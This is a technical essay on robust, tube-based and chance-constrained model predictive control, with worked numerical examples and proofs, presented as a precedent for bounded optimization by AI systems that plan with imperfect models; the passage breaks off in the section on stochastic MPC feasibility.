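# Robust and chance-constrained model predictive control as a precedent for bounded optimization in AI

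## What does a model predictive controller do, and why does model error defeat it?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control. A computer uses a model of a system to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, measures the result, then discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one. Oil refineries and chemical plants were among the early users, from the late 1970s. MPC differs from older kinds of optimal control mainly because it handles limits directly. The planning problem includes constraints such as how far a valve can open or how hot a reactor may get.

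The plan is optimal for the model, but no model matches its system exactly. Control engineers have worked on this problem for about fifty years. Their methods interest AI safety researchers because an AI system may also choose its actions by optimizing over an imperfect model.

### The planning problem

The *state* x is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment (positions, speeds, temperatures), and the *input* u is whatever the controller can set, such as a voltage. The *dynamics* are a rule for the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u), where the plus sign marks the value one time step later. A *cost* ℓ(x, u) scores each step, low being good. *Constraints* confine the state to a set X and the input to a set U, and the *horizon* N is the number of steps that the plan covers. The standard textbook, by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), *Model Predictive Control*, and a set of Stanford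 lecture slides by Richards (2023), *Robust and adaptive MPC*, both write the problem in roughly this form:

> Choose u(0), …, u(N−1) to minimize
>
> ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))
>
> subject to: x(0) is the measured state; x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)); x(k) lies in X and u(k) lies in U at every step; x(N) lies in a terminal set.

The term V and the terminal set represent everything that happens after the horizon. The cost is often a weighted sum of the squared distance from a target and the squared size of the input. A small weight on the input gives aggressive control.

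Ideally, an engineer would have a rule that gives the right input for every possible state. Dynamic programming computes such a rule by working backwards from the end, but this becomes impractical once the state has more than a few dimensions, unless the problem has a very convenient form. As Rawlings and colleagues explain, MPC avoids this problem by computing the rule's value only at the system's current state, which is why it plans again at every step.

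All of this assumes that the predictions come true. A controller that plans on this assumption is a *nominal* controller, and its model, which has no error term, is the nominal model. The real system behaves more like x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, where the *disturbance* w is the actual next state minus the predicted one.

### Plans that end up on the limit

An optimizer stops improving a plan either because the cost has reached a minimum, where any small change to the plan would raise it, or because a constraint blocks further improvement. In the second case engineers call the constraint *active*, meaning that the plan lies exactly on it and would score better beyond it. If the cost is linear, only the second case occurs, apart from ties. The second case is also common in industry, where the most profitable way to run a plant is often at the highest temperature or fill level that the limits allow.

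Model error does much less harm away from the limits than at them. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, compared the nominal controller with an ideal one that fully accounts for the noise. They proved that for smooth, unconstrained problems, the two controllers' inputs differ by an amount of order σ², where σ is roughly the standard deviation of the noise. Because the cost is flat around its minimum, an input error of size δ raises it by about δ², so the nominal controller's extra cost is of order σ⁴. Halving small noise therefore cuts the extra cost by a factor of about sixteen.

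They then tried it on a small unstable system with a lower bound on the state, imposed through a steep penalty. The fourth-order rule held for small σ, but at around σ = 0.1 it failed for the larger starting values, roughly when the bound took effect. Messerer and colleagues conclude that controllers which account for uncertainty can do much better than nominal ones only when disturbances are large or there are constraints.

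A system with a single number for its state is enough to show the constrained case:

> x⁺ = x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.5 and the limit x ≤ 10.

The controller collects a reward equal to x at every step. (Think of x as the temperature of a reactor that yields more when hot.) The nominal model drops w, and the best nominal plan is obvious: go up by 1 per step until x reaches 10, then stay there. So the input is u = 1 while x is below 9, and u = 10 − x from then on. Put that second rule into the real system and the result is

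> x⁺ = x + (10 − x) + w = 10 + w.

The state settles around 10 and is over the limit whenever w is positive. If w is symmetric around zero, that is about half of all steps. A few steps of a possible run:

| Measured x | Input u | Predicted next x | Disturbance w | Actual next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | +0.6 | 10 | +0.3 | 10.3 (over) |
| 10.3 | −0.3 | 10 | −0.2 | 9.8 |
| 9.8 | +0.2 | 10 | +0.4 | 10.4 (over) |
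| 10.4 | −0.4 | 10 | −0.1 | 9.9 |

The model's accuracy does not affect how often the state exceeds the limit. If the disturbance shrinks to |w| ≤ 0.001, the state still exceeds the limit on half of the steps, but by less. If w is uniform between −a and a, the overshoot averages a/4 per step, or 0.125 here, so it shrinks in proportion to the error, much more slowly than the fourth-order loss. Whether the overshoot matters depends on what the limit is for. Being a thousandth of a degree too hot is usually fine, and moving a thousandth of a millimetre into a wall may be too.

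The same thing happens in less trivial simulations. The manual page *Robust MPC* for the software package LinearMPC.jl simulates a moving object with a position limit of 0.5 and a target of exactly 0.5. Random errors of at most 0.005 per step push the nominal controller over the limit, and a constant error at the worst value makes the violation large. A version that plans with a stricter limit stays within the original limit in both runs, though the manual calls its response "quite conservative". *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) simulates a nonlinear plant with a disturbance that varies by up to 27,500 watts either way, half its nominal value. The nominal controller breaks a temperature limit as early as 400 seconds into the simulation. Both simulations serve to introduce a robust method, and the first puts the target right on the limit, so they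 are evidence that the failure is real but not of how often it occurs in working plants.

### Why replanning does not cure it

Replanning does stop errors from piling up. Rawlings and colleagues work through nearly the same system, x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 1 and no limit on x, where the aim is to bring x from 1 towards zero over three steps. If the controller fixes all three inputs in advance, disturbances can leave the final state anywhere between −2.92 and 3.08. If it picks each input after measuring the state, their control laws narrow that range to between −1.62 and 1.78. The range can never be narrower than that of the last disturbance, which arrives after the last correction.

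The same problem occurs on every row of the table above. The controller measures 10.3 and corrects for all of the old error by aiming at 10 again, and then a new error arrives. In the nominal problem, the controller has no reason to aim for 9.5 instead, because both plans satisfy the constraint in the prediction and 10 scores better. A longer horizon does not help, because the first move of the plan stays the same.

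A constant error is worse in that it repeats on every step. If w is always +0.3, the controller measures 10.3, moves down by 0.3, predicts 10, and gets 10.3 again. Engineers can correct this by estimating the constant offset from past measurements and adding it to the model, a method called offset-free MPC. LinearMPC.jl similarly notes that if a sensor can measure a disturbance, the controller can plan for it without a stricter limit. The half-of-all-steps result needs only the remaining part of w, which nobody can predict.

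A second problem is that the optimization may have no solution. In the table, the system is sometimes at 10.3, which is outside X. In Richards's form, the constraint also applies to the current state, so the optimization has no solution at 10.3. The calculation above avoids this by applying the limit only from the next state onwards. But if w reaches 1.5, the state can land on 11.5, and no allowed input can bring it back to 10 in one step.

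Engineers want *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. In the nominal case, where the model is assumed to be exact, standard conditions guarantee this. The main one is a terminal set in which a simple backup rule can keep the state forever while respecting all constraints. The proof assumes that the next state is the predicted one. Rawlings and colleagues warn that under uncertainty, the state may leave the region where the problem has a solution.

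In practice, many engineers soften the state constraints by letting the plan exceed a limit by some amount ε and penalizing the excess. Input constraints can stay hard, since a valve cannot open past fully open whatever number the computer sends. Softening is useful because the state limits can no longer leave the computer without a solution, but it does not keep the state under 10. The nominal plan still goes to 10, or slightly past it if the penalty is mild.

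### What goes into w

So far w has looked like noise from outside. It also has to cover everything that is wrong with the model: parameters with the wrong values, fast dynamics that somebody left out to keep things simple, errors in measuring the state. For linear systems, *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) writes this out. If the real system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w and the controller's model has Ā and B̄ in place of A and B, then the "total disturbance" is

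> (A − Ā)x + (B − B̄)u + w.

The first two terms depend on the state and the input, and so on what the controller does. Suppose the input in the one-number system acts 20 per cent more strongly than it does in the model. The total disturbance is then 0.2u + w, which stays within 0.5 when the input is zero and can reach 0.7 when the input is at full strength. A bound on the error therefore holds over some range of states and inputs and may fail outside it. The controller in *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, for example, sometimes lets the state leave the permitted set, so no bound could be derived in advance from fixed limits on the state. The paper instead uses a deliberately oversized bound estimated from simulated errors.

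### The same trouble in the 1970s

Control theory had a version of this problem before MPC was widespread. The field's leading method at the time was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It takes a linear model with Gaussian noise, estimates the state from noisy measurements, and feeds that estimate into the linear rule that minimizes an expected quadratic cost. Bernhardsson and Åström write in their lectures *Control System Design* that LQG was popular because it was automatic, handled many inputs and outputs at once, and showed engineers the best performance they could hope for. Space and aircraft projects used it, often with good models.

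It also seemed safe. Engineers measure safety here by the *stability margin*, which is how far the real system can depart from the model before the feedback loop becomes unstable. This margin is generous when the controller can measure the full state instead of estimating it. The loop then stays stable as long as the input has at least half the effect the model assumes.

LQG control then disappointed in applications, beginning in 1975 according to Safonov and Fan's editorial for a journal issue on stability margins (1997). In one classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with a remark on the need for "common sense". In 1978 John Doyle, working for Honeywell, showed that LQG regulators have no guaranteed stability margins (Doyle 1978, *Guaranteed margins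 for LQG regulators*).

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. For suitable weights and noise levels, an arbitrarily small error in the strength of the input, in either direction, makes the loop unstable. The margin shrinks as the weight on the input gets smaller, so more aggressive designs are more fragile. As a repair, Doyle suggested designing the state estimator for fictitious extra noise, which gives up some of its optimality. The paper ended the hope that optimality would also bring robustness, but it did not start robust control on its own. Safonov and Fan list it as one milestone among many, after several from 1975 to 1977.

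LQG has no constraints, so the loop fails by going unstable, not by crossing a limit as in the x = 10 example. LQG handles noise well. For linear systems with quadratic cost and independent noise, the nominal rule is exactly optimal, an old theorem that Messerer and colleagues take as their starting point. The model included the noise but not the error in the input's strength, and the optimization left no margin for that error.

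Robust MPC deliberately leaves a margin for error. It plans with stricter constraints than the real ones, or keeps the system inside a *tube*, a band around the plan that the real state cannot leave. In the one-number system, this means aiming below 10 and collecting less reward. Richards lists goals for such a controller, the first being that the state obeys its constraints for every disturbance in some set W, and adds that this requires some knowledge of or assumptions about f and W.

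Applying this idea to AI raises two questions. The first is whether a controller that gives up reward to keep a margin is a kind of mild optimizer, one that pursues its goal only to an adequate degree. The second is whether its guarantee still holds when the model is an open-ended world model, a learned model of how actions change the environment, for which nobody can specify W.

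## How do tightened constraints and tubes produce a guarantee?

In tube MPC, a planner uses the nominal model to make a plan, and a simple feedback rule pulls the real state back towards it. An engineer can calculate beforehand how far the real state may drift from the plan, so the planner can leave that much room before every limit.

Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) introduced the standard version for linear systems in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*. In the same year, Raković and Mayne published a variant with a short proof in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*.

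### The plan and the error

The system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices and w lies in a bounded set W. Alongside the real state x, the controller keeps a nominal state z, which follows the model exactly and has its own input v:

> z⁺ = Az + Bv.

The *error* is the gap e = x − z. The real system receives the planned input plus a correction proportional to the error,

> u = v + K(x − z),

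where the *gain* K is a matrix that the engineer fixes in advance. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

> e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

The plan's z and v do not appear in this equation, so the bound on the error is the same for every plan. The engineer picks K so that A + BK is *stable*, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any vector towards zero. The effects of old disturbances then fade, and the error stays bounded because each new disturbance is bounded.

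In the one-number system, A and B are both 1. With K = −1, the control law is u = v − (x − z) and A + BK = 0, so e⁺ = w. Each correction cancels the old error and leaves only the newest disturbance, so the error never exceeds 0.5 in either direction.

### How wide the tube has to be

A set S is *robust invariant* for the error if an error that starts in S stays in S, whatever disturbance from W occurs. In symbols,

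> (A + BK)S ⊕ W ⊆ S,

where ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of the other. Here S is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The tube consists of copies of S centred on the planned states, one for each step.

The smallest possible S adds up everything that past disturbances can still contribute:

> W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ …

This sum usually has infinitely many terms. If K were −0.5, half of the old error would survive each step and the error could reach 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which is 1. In practice engineers stop after n terms and enlarge the result a little. In *The Implicit Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control*, Raković (2023) divides the sum of the first n terms by 1 − α if n steps of feedback shrink every disturbance to within a fraction α of W. For K = −0.5, the first three terms add up to 0.875 and α is 0.125, so the result is 0.875/0.875 = 1,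 which is exact. In general the result is slightly too large, which is safe.

With many state variables, S becomes a polytope with an enormous number of faces. According to Raković, computing it explicitly would make the method impractical for all but geometrically simple problems. His version never constructs S. To check that the real state is in the tube, the solver looks for a list of allowed disturbances that would add up to the present error. Ordinary linear and quadratic programming software can do this.

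### Shrinking the limits

The plan has to respect the limits with room for any error in S. The nominal states that do so form the set X ⊖ S, which contains every z such that z + e lies in X for all e in S. Engineers call this operation the Minkowski or Pontryagin difference. The inputs shrink as well, to U ⊖ KS, because the correction Ke needs part of the actuator's range. At every step the controller then solves this problem:

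> Choose z(0) and v(0), …, v(N−1) to minimize the cost of the nominal plan
>
> subject to: x lies in z(0) ⊕ S; z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k); z(k) lies in X ⊖ S and v(k) lies in U ⊖ KS at every step; z(N) lies in a terminal set Z_f.

When the constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, this is a quadratic program, which Raković and Mayne describe as only marginally more complex than the one in ordinary MPC.

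In the example the limits become z ≤ 9.5 and |v| ≤ 0.5, which leaves half of the input range for corrections. If the system and the plan both start at 0, the plan needs 19 steps to reach 9.5 because it can rise by only 0.5 per step, while the nominal plan needs 10 steps to reach 10.

The real system need not be this slow, because z(0) does not have to equal x. Mayne and colleagues made the nominal starting state a free variable in the optimization, subject to x being inside the tube. At x = 0 the best choice is z(0) = 0.5, since a higher z earns more reward. The planned input is 0.5, the correction adds another 0.5, and the system receives u = 1. The same thing happens at the next step, so the real state climbs as fast as under the nominal controller, apart from disturbances, even though each separate plan is slow. Over all states up to 10, the controller reduces to u = 9.5 − x, capped at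 1. These are the same starting state and disturbances that took the nominal controller over the limit twice:

| Measured x | Input u | Predicted next x | Disturbance w | Actual next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | +0.1 | 9.5 | +0.3 | 9.8 |
| 9.8 | −0.3 | 9.5 | −0.2 | 9.3 |
| 9.3 | +0.2 | 9.5 | +0.4 | 9.9 |
| 9.9 | −0.4 | 9.5 | −0.1 | 9.4 |

The state now settles around 9.5 and never passes 10. No controller could safely target a higher value in this system, because some allowed disturbance would push the state past 10 whenever the predicted value is above 9.5.

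Larger systems can lose more room. Raković and Mayne tried their controller on a double integrator, a textbook system with a position and a velocity. The upper limits were 1.85 for position and 2 for velocity, the input could range from -2.4 to 2.4, and disturbances could reach 0.5 in both position and velocity. They optimized the feedback to use up as little of the limits as possible. The margin, calculated from the matrix they print, still takes about 0.93 off the position limit and 1.0 off the velocity limit, about half of each, and about 0.88 off the input limit.

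### Why the limits hold at every step

For the steps that a plan covers, the proof is short:

1. The optimization requires that x lies in z(0) ⊕ S, so the error starts in S.
2. S is robust invariant, so the error under the feedback law is still in S at the next step, and at every step after that.
3. Each planned z lies in X ⊖ S. By definition, adding any error in S gives a state in X, so the real state obeys its limits.
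4. Each planned v lies in U ⊖ KS, so adding the correction Ke gives an input in U.

However, a plan covers only N steps, and the controller discards it after one, so the guarantee lasts only if the controller can always find another plan. This property, called recursive feasibility, depends on the terminal set Z_f. The engineer chooses Z_f together with a backup rule v = K_f z, so that under the rule a nominal state in Z_f stays in Z_f, and both the state and the input respect the tightened limits. The engineer can ignore disturbances here because S already accounts for them. K_f may differ from K, as in Raković's version, although *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses one gain for both.

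Suppose the controller has found a feasible plan z(0), …, z(N) with inputs v(0), …, v(N−1), and has applied the first input with its correction. A disturbance occurs, and the controller measures the new state x⁺. We can form a candidate for the next plan that meets every requirement by shifting the old plan one step, which means dropping z(0) and v(0), keeping the rest, and adding one step of the backup rule at the end.

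- It starts at z(1), and x⁺ lies in z(1) ⊕ S by the invariance of S.
- The states z(1), …, z(N−1) and the inputs v(1), …, v(N−1) met the tightened limits in the old plan, and the limits have not changed.
- z(N) was in Z_f, so it meets the tightened limits, and so does the backup input K_f z(N).
- The new final state is in Z_f, because the backup rule never leads out of it.

So a feasible plan now implies a feasible plan at the next step, and by induction at every later step.

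In the example, the backup rule can be to stay put (v = 0), which works from any z up to 9.5. With a horizon of three steps and x = 8.2, the best plan starts at z(0) = 8.7 and continues to 9.2, 9.5 and 9.5, with inputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The system receives u = 0.5 − (8.2 − 8.7) = 1, so the next real state lies between 8.7 and 9.7. All of these values are within 0.5 of 9.2, so the shifted plan 9.2, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 is feasible whichever disturbance occurred. The optimizer therefore has at least one feasible plan at the next step, and it may find a better one.

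The proof doesn't use the cost function or require the plan to be optimal. Raković and Mayne note that the result holds for any feasible plan. A badly chosen reward can therefore make the controller do useless things inside the limits, but it cannot take the system past them. Because the plan need not be optimal, the controller can also follow the old plan with its feedback rule if the computer runs out of time, as Richards points out.

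The cost does matter for *stability*, a separate claim about where the state ends up. Suppose the cost measures the distance from a target at zero. Each step under the backup rule must then also reduce the terminal cost V by at least that step's cost. The shifted plan's cost is then lower than the old plan's by at least ℓ(z(0), v(0)), and the best new plan's cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. Raković and Mayne use this to prove that the state approaches S exponentially fast. Continuing disturbances keep it from converging to the target itself. The running example has a linear reward and no such target, so this part of the theorem does not apply to it, but the part about the limits does.

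### Other ways to buy the same guarantee

The prediction has to include the feedback. If it leaves out future corrections, the errors add up, and the margin in the example grows by 0.5 per step, reaching 5 after 10 steps. A plan from 0 would then climb to 6.5 by the seventh step and have to come back down. If the state also had a lower limit at 0, the only permitted state 10 steps ahead would be 5, and any longer horizon would leave no feasible plan. Richards warns that planning without feedback can leave very few workable starting states, particularly when the system is unstable on its own.

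Min-max MPC with feedback, which Scokaert and Mayne proposed in 1998, is at the other extreme. The controller plans a separate input sequence for every extreme sequence of disturbances, rather than using one fixed correction rule, and minimizes the worst-case cost. The inputs can differ only once the states have differed. The example has two extreme disturbances per step, +0.5 and −0.5, so there are 1,024 sequences over 10 steps and more than a million over 20. Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues note in *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2020) that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even for linear systems with only additive disturbances. Tube MPC avoids the branching by fixing K. It applies the worst case only to the constraints and minimizes the cost of the nominal plan rather than the worst-case cost.

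Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa published a close relative of the tube in 2001. Their plan starts at the measured state, where the error is zero, and the margin grows from step to step as new disturbances become possible:

> E(0) = {0}, E(k+1) = (A + BK)E(k) ⊕ W.

The shifted-plan argument has to change here because the new plan must start at the state that actually occurred. If w pushed the system off the old plan, the feedback shrinks the deviation to (A + BK)ᵏw after k more steps, and the shifted plan has to include that deviation. For the same moment, the old plan left a margin of E(k+1), while the new one needs only E(k). The difference is exactly enough to cover (A + BK)ᵏw. The terminal set must now be invariant for the real system with its disturbances, and the engineer shrinks it by E(N).

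In *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations*, Zanon and Gros (2021) proved that every plan feasible with a constant tube has a feasible counterpart under step-wise tightening, but the reverse does not hold. The step-wise method can therefore start from at least as many states. In most cases both methods give the same input, as they do in the running example. To show a case where they differ, Zanon and Gros simulated an unstable system with two state variables and a deliberately short horizon of four steps. From one starting state, the step-wise controller used its input at full strength, which the constant tube did not permit, and achieved a lower cost.

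### When the model is also uncertain

Everything so far requires A and B to be right. If they are wrong, the engineer has to use the total disturbance, which depends on the input. In the earlier example, where the input could be up to 20 per cent stronger than in the model, the total disturbance was 0.2u + w and could reach 0.7. A constant tube has to allow for 0.7 everywhere, which gives z ≤ 9.3 and |v| ≤ 0.3. But a plan that rests near the limit has v = 0 and uses its input only for corrections. If the error is at most s, the correction is at most s, and the next error is at most 0.5 + 0.2s. This bound settles at s = 0.625, so a planner that took it into account could rest at 9.375 instead of 9.3.

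Bujarbaruah and colleagues use margins of this kind, which depend on the planned states and inputs. They assume that the errors in A and B lie in known convex sets and do the demanding calculation of their effects beforehand, which leaves a convex problem to solve at each step. In their simulations, the controller ran 3 to 20 times faster than an earlier tube method and worked from a set of starting states about 4 per cent larger. They keep a safe backup policy in case the optimization has no solution.

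Other designs relax other parts of the tube. *Homothetic tube model predictive control with multi-step predictors* (2023) allows for a set of possible parameters. It optimizes the cost for one nominal parameter but requires a terminal set that is invariant for every parameter in the set, which is harder to satisfy as the parameter set grows. *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* (2024) optimizes the feedback and the disturbance set while the controller runs. To limit the extra computation, it optimizes the tube and the nominal plan separately and asynchronously. In *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023), the controller re-estimates the disturbance set from data and rescales S by a formula instead of recomputing it. In the running example, if the controller estimated from the data that disturbances reach only 0.25, the planning limit would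 rise from 9.5 to 9.75, which is safe only as long as disturbances stay within 0.25.

For nonlinear systems the plan no longer drops out of the error equation. The feedback may work well around one planned state and badly around another. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, assume that the system is *incrementally stabilizable*: some feedback makes any trajectory that starts near a planned one converge towards it, by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1 per step. The controller can then describe the whole tube by a single number s, its size, which follows

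> s⁺ = ρs + w̃,

where w̃ is an upper bound on the disturbance near the planned state and input. Each constraint gets a margin proportional to s. The optimization gains only one extra state and one extra input, so it remains about as hard as nominal MPC. The controller also avoids regions where the model is too uncertain, even when no constraint is nearby.

Describing the error with one number makes the tube rougher, because the error may be large in one direction and small in another. It also requires a stronger assumption, that the bound w̃ holds for every state in the tube, since the real state could be anywhere in it. Köhler and colleagues mention simpler methods that use no stabilizing feedback and bound only how quickly two trajectories can separate. These are easy to apply but become very conservative over long horizons, for the same reason that the margin in the example reached 5.

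### The premises

Raković numbers ten assumptions for linear tube MPC. Two of them concern the cost and the stability result. The proof that the limits hold needs the following:

| Premise | Where the proof uses it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right form, with exact A and B or with every mismatch inside w | Subtracting the two equations removes the plan | x⁺ = x + u + w |
| W is bounded and known, and every future disturbance lies in it | Invariance of S | \|w\| ≤ 0.5 |
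| The controller measures the state exactly before each input | The correction, and the requirement that x lies in the tube | x is a reading without error |
| X and U contain every limit that matters | Step from the tightened limits to the real ones | x ≤ 10 and \|u\| ≤ 1 |
| A robust invariant S exists and fits inside the limits | Without it no nominal plan is possible | 0.5 is less than the input range of 1 |
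| A terminal set and a backup rule exist | Last step of the shifted plan | Stay put at any z ≤ 9.5 |
| The first problem has a solution | Start of the induction | x ≤ 10 at the start |

The computer also has to return a feasible plan in time or keep the shifted one, and the actuator has to apply the input the controller sends.

Some of these premises can be relaxed. If sensors are noisy, engineers can widen the tube to include the error in the state estimate, but then they also need a bound on that error. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded S exists for it, and controllers instead use tubes that contain the state only with a stated probability. Other premises can be false. If disturbances in the example could reach 1.2, cancelling one would take an input of 1.2, which exceeds the system's limit, so no suitable S would exist and no controller could keep the state under 10 forever.

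An engineer would discover that last problem before running the system, because a calculation can check whether S fits, whether the terminal set is invariant and whether the first problem has a solution. The calculation assumes that the form of the model, the set W, the quality of the measurements and the list of limits are right for the real system. Raković writes that future disturbances are "guaranteed" to lie in W, but the theorem assumes this and does not prove it. A single disturbance of 0.6 while the plan is at 9.5 can put the state at 10.1. The planning problem then has no solution, because no z up to 9.5 is within 0.5 of the real state.

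## What do chance constraints promise, and what do they leave out?

The tube guarantee needs a bound on every disturbance, and often nobody knows one. An engineer may know how strong the wind usually is and still be unable to name a strongest possible gust, except one so strong that the tube would leave no room for a plan. A *chance constraint* asks for less. The limit has to hold only with a stated probability:

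> P(g(x) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here g(x) ≤ 0 is the original limit (in the running example, g(x) = x − 10), and the *risk level* ε is the largest violation probability the engineer accepts. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out the idea for planning problems in industry. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) showed that, for linear decision rules, such problems can often be turned into problems with no random quantities. Stochastic MPC relies on the same conversion. It replaces the probability with a margin that tightens the limits the controller plans with, much as in tube MPC.

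### From a probability to a margin

Suppose that w in the running example is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. With the feedback K = −1, the real state is the planned state plus the newest disturbance. Then

> P(z + w ≤ 10) = Φ((10 − z)/0.2),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a. For a risk level of 5%, this has to be at least 0.95, which means

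> z ≤ 10 − 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 10 − 0.2 × 1.645 = 9.67.

The margin is a quantile of the normal distribution times the standard deviation. With several state variables and a linear limit hᵀx ≤ b, the standard deviation becomes √(hᵀΣh), where Σ is the error covariance matrix. The conversion is exact for a single linear constraint with Gaussian noise (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*).

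The earlier tube limit of 9.5 is stricter than 9.67, but it no longer guarantees that the constraint holds, because it only allows for disturbances up to 0.5, or 2.5 standard deviations. Normal noise exceeds that on 0.6% of steps.

Random errors also build up more slowly than worst-case errors, because they partly cancel, while the worst case requires every disturbance to push in the same direction. With K = −0.5, which leaves half of each error after each step, the worst-case margin doubled from 0.5 to 1. If the errors are random and independent, their variances add up to 0.04 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …) = 0.053. The standard deviation therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.23, and the margin rises by about 15%, from 0.33 to 0.38.

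### When the distribution is unknown

An engineer who knows only the mean and the standard deviation σ can use Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, which gives a margin of σ√((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 5% this is 4.36 standard deviations, or 0.87 in the example, so z can be at most 9.13. No smaller margin works for every distribution with this mean and σ. Noise that is usually −0.046 but jumps to +0.87 on one step in twenty has mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, so the margin has to allow for it. If the noise is normal, most of the margin is unnecessary.

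The waste grows with the number of state variables. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) replaces the robust invariant set of tube MPC with a *probabilistic reachable set*, which contains the error at each step with at least a given probability. By its formulas, a 95% ellipsoidal set for two state variables has a radius of 2.4 standard deviations if the noise is Gaussian and 6.3 if only the noise's mean and covariance are known.

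The *scenario approach* uses samples instead of a formula for the distribution. It draws N disturbances (or N whole sequences of them), requires the plan to respect the limits for all N, and solves the resulting problem as if there were no others. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, compare this to learning from data: a solution that satisfies the "training" constraints will probably satisfy most of the unseen ones. Their later paper, *The scenario approach to robust control design*, gives an explicit number of samples for a chosen level of risk. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) states such a bound as

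> N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n),

where n is the number of decision variables and β is the probability of having drawn a misleading sample. The two probabilities do different jobs. Once the engineer has drawn the samples and computed a plan, ε limits how often new disturbances break the constraint. As *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) explains, β is the risk that the sample was a bad one and that the limit ε therefore does not hold.

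The running example has one decision variable, z. For ε = 5% and β = one in a million, the formula requires 593 samples, and the largest sampled disturbance becomes the margin. That margin is too small to meet the 5% limit only if none of the samples falls in the top 5% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ᴺ. So 270 samples would be enough, less than half the number the general formula requires. With 593 samples, the margin is usually about 0.6, nearly double what normal noise requires, and the average violation rate is 1 in 594 instead of the permitted 1 in 20.

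The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a smaller β requires few extra samples because β appears inside a logarithm. But the samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the disturbances the controller will meet. The problem must also be convex, and *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes the method as being for such problems. For non-convex problems, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) proposed assessing the risk only after finding the solution, by counting how many of the samples are needed to determine it. The engineer therefore cannot fix the risk level in advance.

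### One step or the whole run

The 5% in these calculations applies to each step separately. If the planned state stays at 9.67 and the disturbances are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To limit the probability of any violation during those 20 steps to 5%, an engineer needs a *joint* chance constraint, the subject of *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

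Joint constraints are hard to compute because they depend on the joint distribution of all 20 states. The usual workaround is Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the per-step risks add up to 5%, the joint risk is at most 5%. Dividing the 5% equally gives 0.25% per step, a quantile of 2.81 and a limit of z ≤ 9.44. An exact calculation for independent disturbances also gives 9.44, so using Boole's inequality here makes the limit almost no stricter than necessary.

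Boole's inequality greatly overestimates the joint risk when errors are strongly correlated. If the first disturbance repeats on every step, one run in twenty is over the limit the whole time and the other nineteen never are. The joint risk at 9.67 is then 5%, the same as the per-step risk, but Boole's inequality counts that 5% twenty times. The example also shows that a per-step constraint allows either occasional violations in many runs or a few runs that fail from start to finish.

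The planner does not have to divide the risk equally among the steps, and choosing each step's share is called *risk allocation*. Suppose the system starts at 0 and climbs by 1 per step. Its first nine planned states are 1 to 9, where the chance of passing 10 is practically zero, so an equal division wastes nine of the twenty shares. If the planner splits the whole 5% among the remaining eleven steps instead, each gets 0.45%, and the limit on the planned state rises from 9.44 to 9.48.

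A controller can choose the shares while it runs, but this makes the optimization harder because the normal quantile is a non-convex function of the risk. If the controller also optimizes the feedback, the problem contains products of the two choices. Barbosa and Löfberg report that earlier methods alternated between the two, with no guarantee of converging even to a local optimum. Their controller picks the feedback from a precomputed list and replaces the quantile with a convex approximation, so that standard software can solve for both at once.

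### Why the next plan may not exist

The shifted plan in tube MPC always works because the tube covers every disturbance, whereas a plan that satisfies a chance constraint covers only most of them. In *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015) explain that the probability of violating the constraint at a given future moment changes as time passes, even if the controller sticks to its plan.

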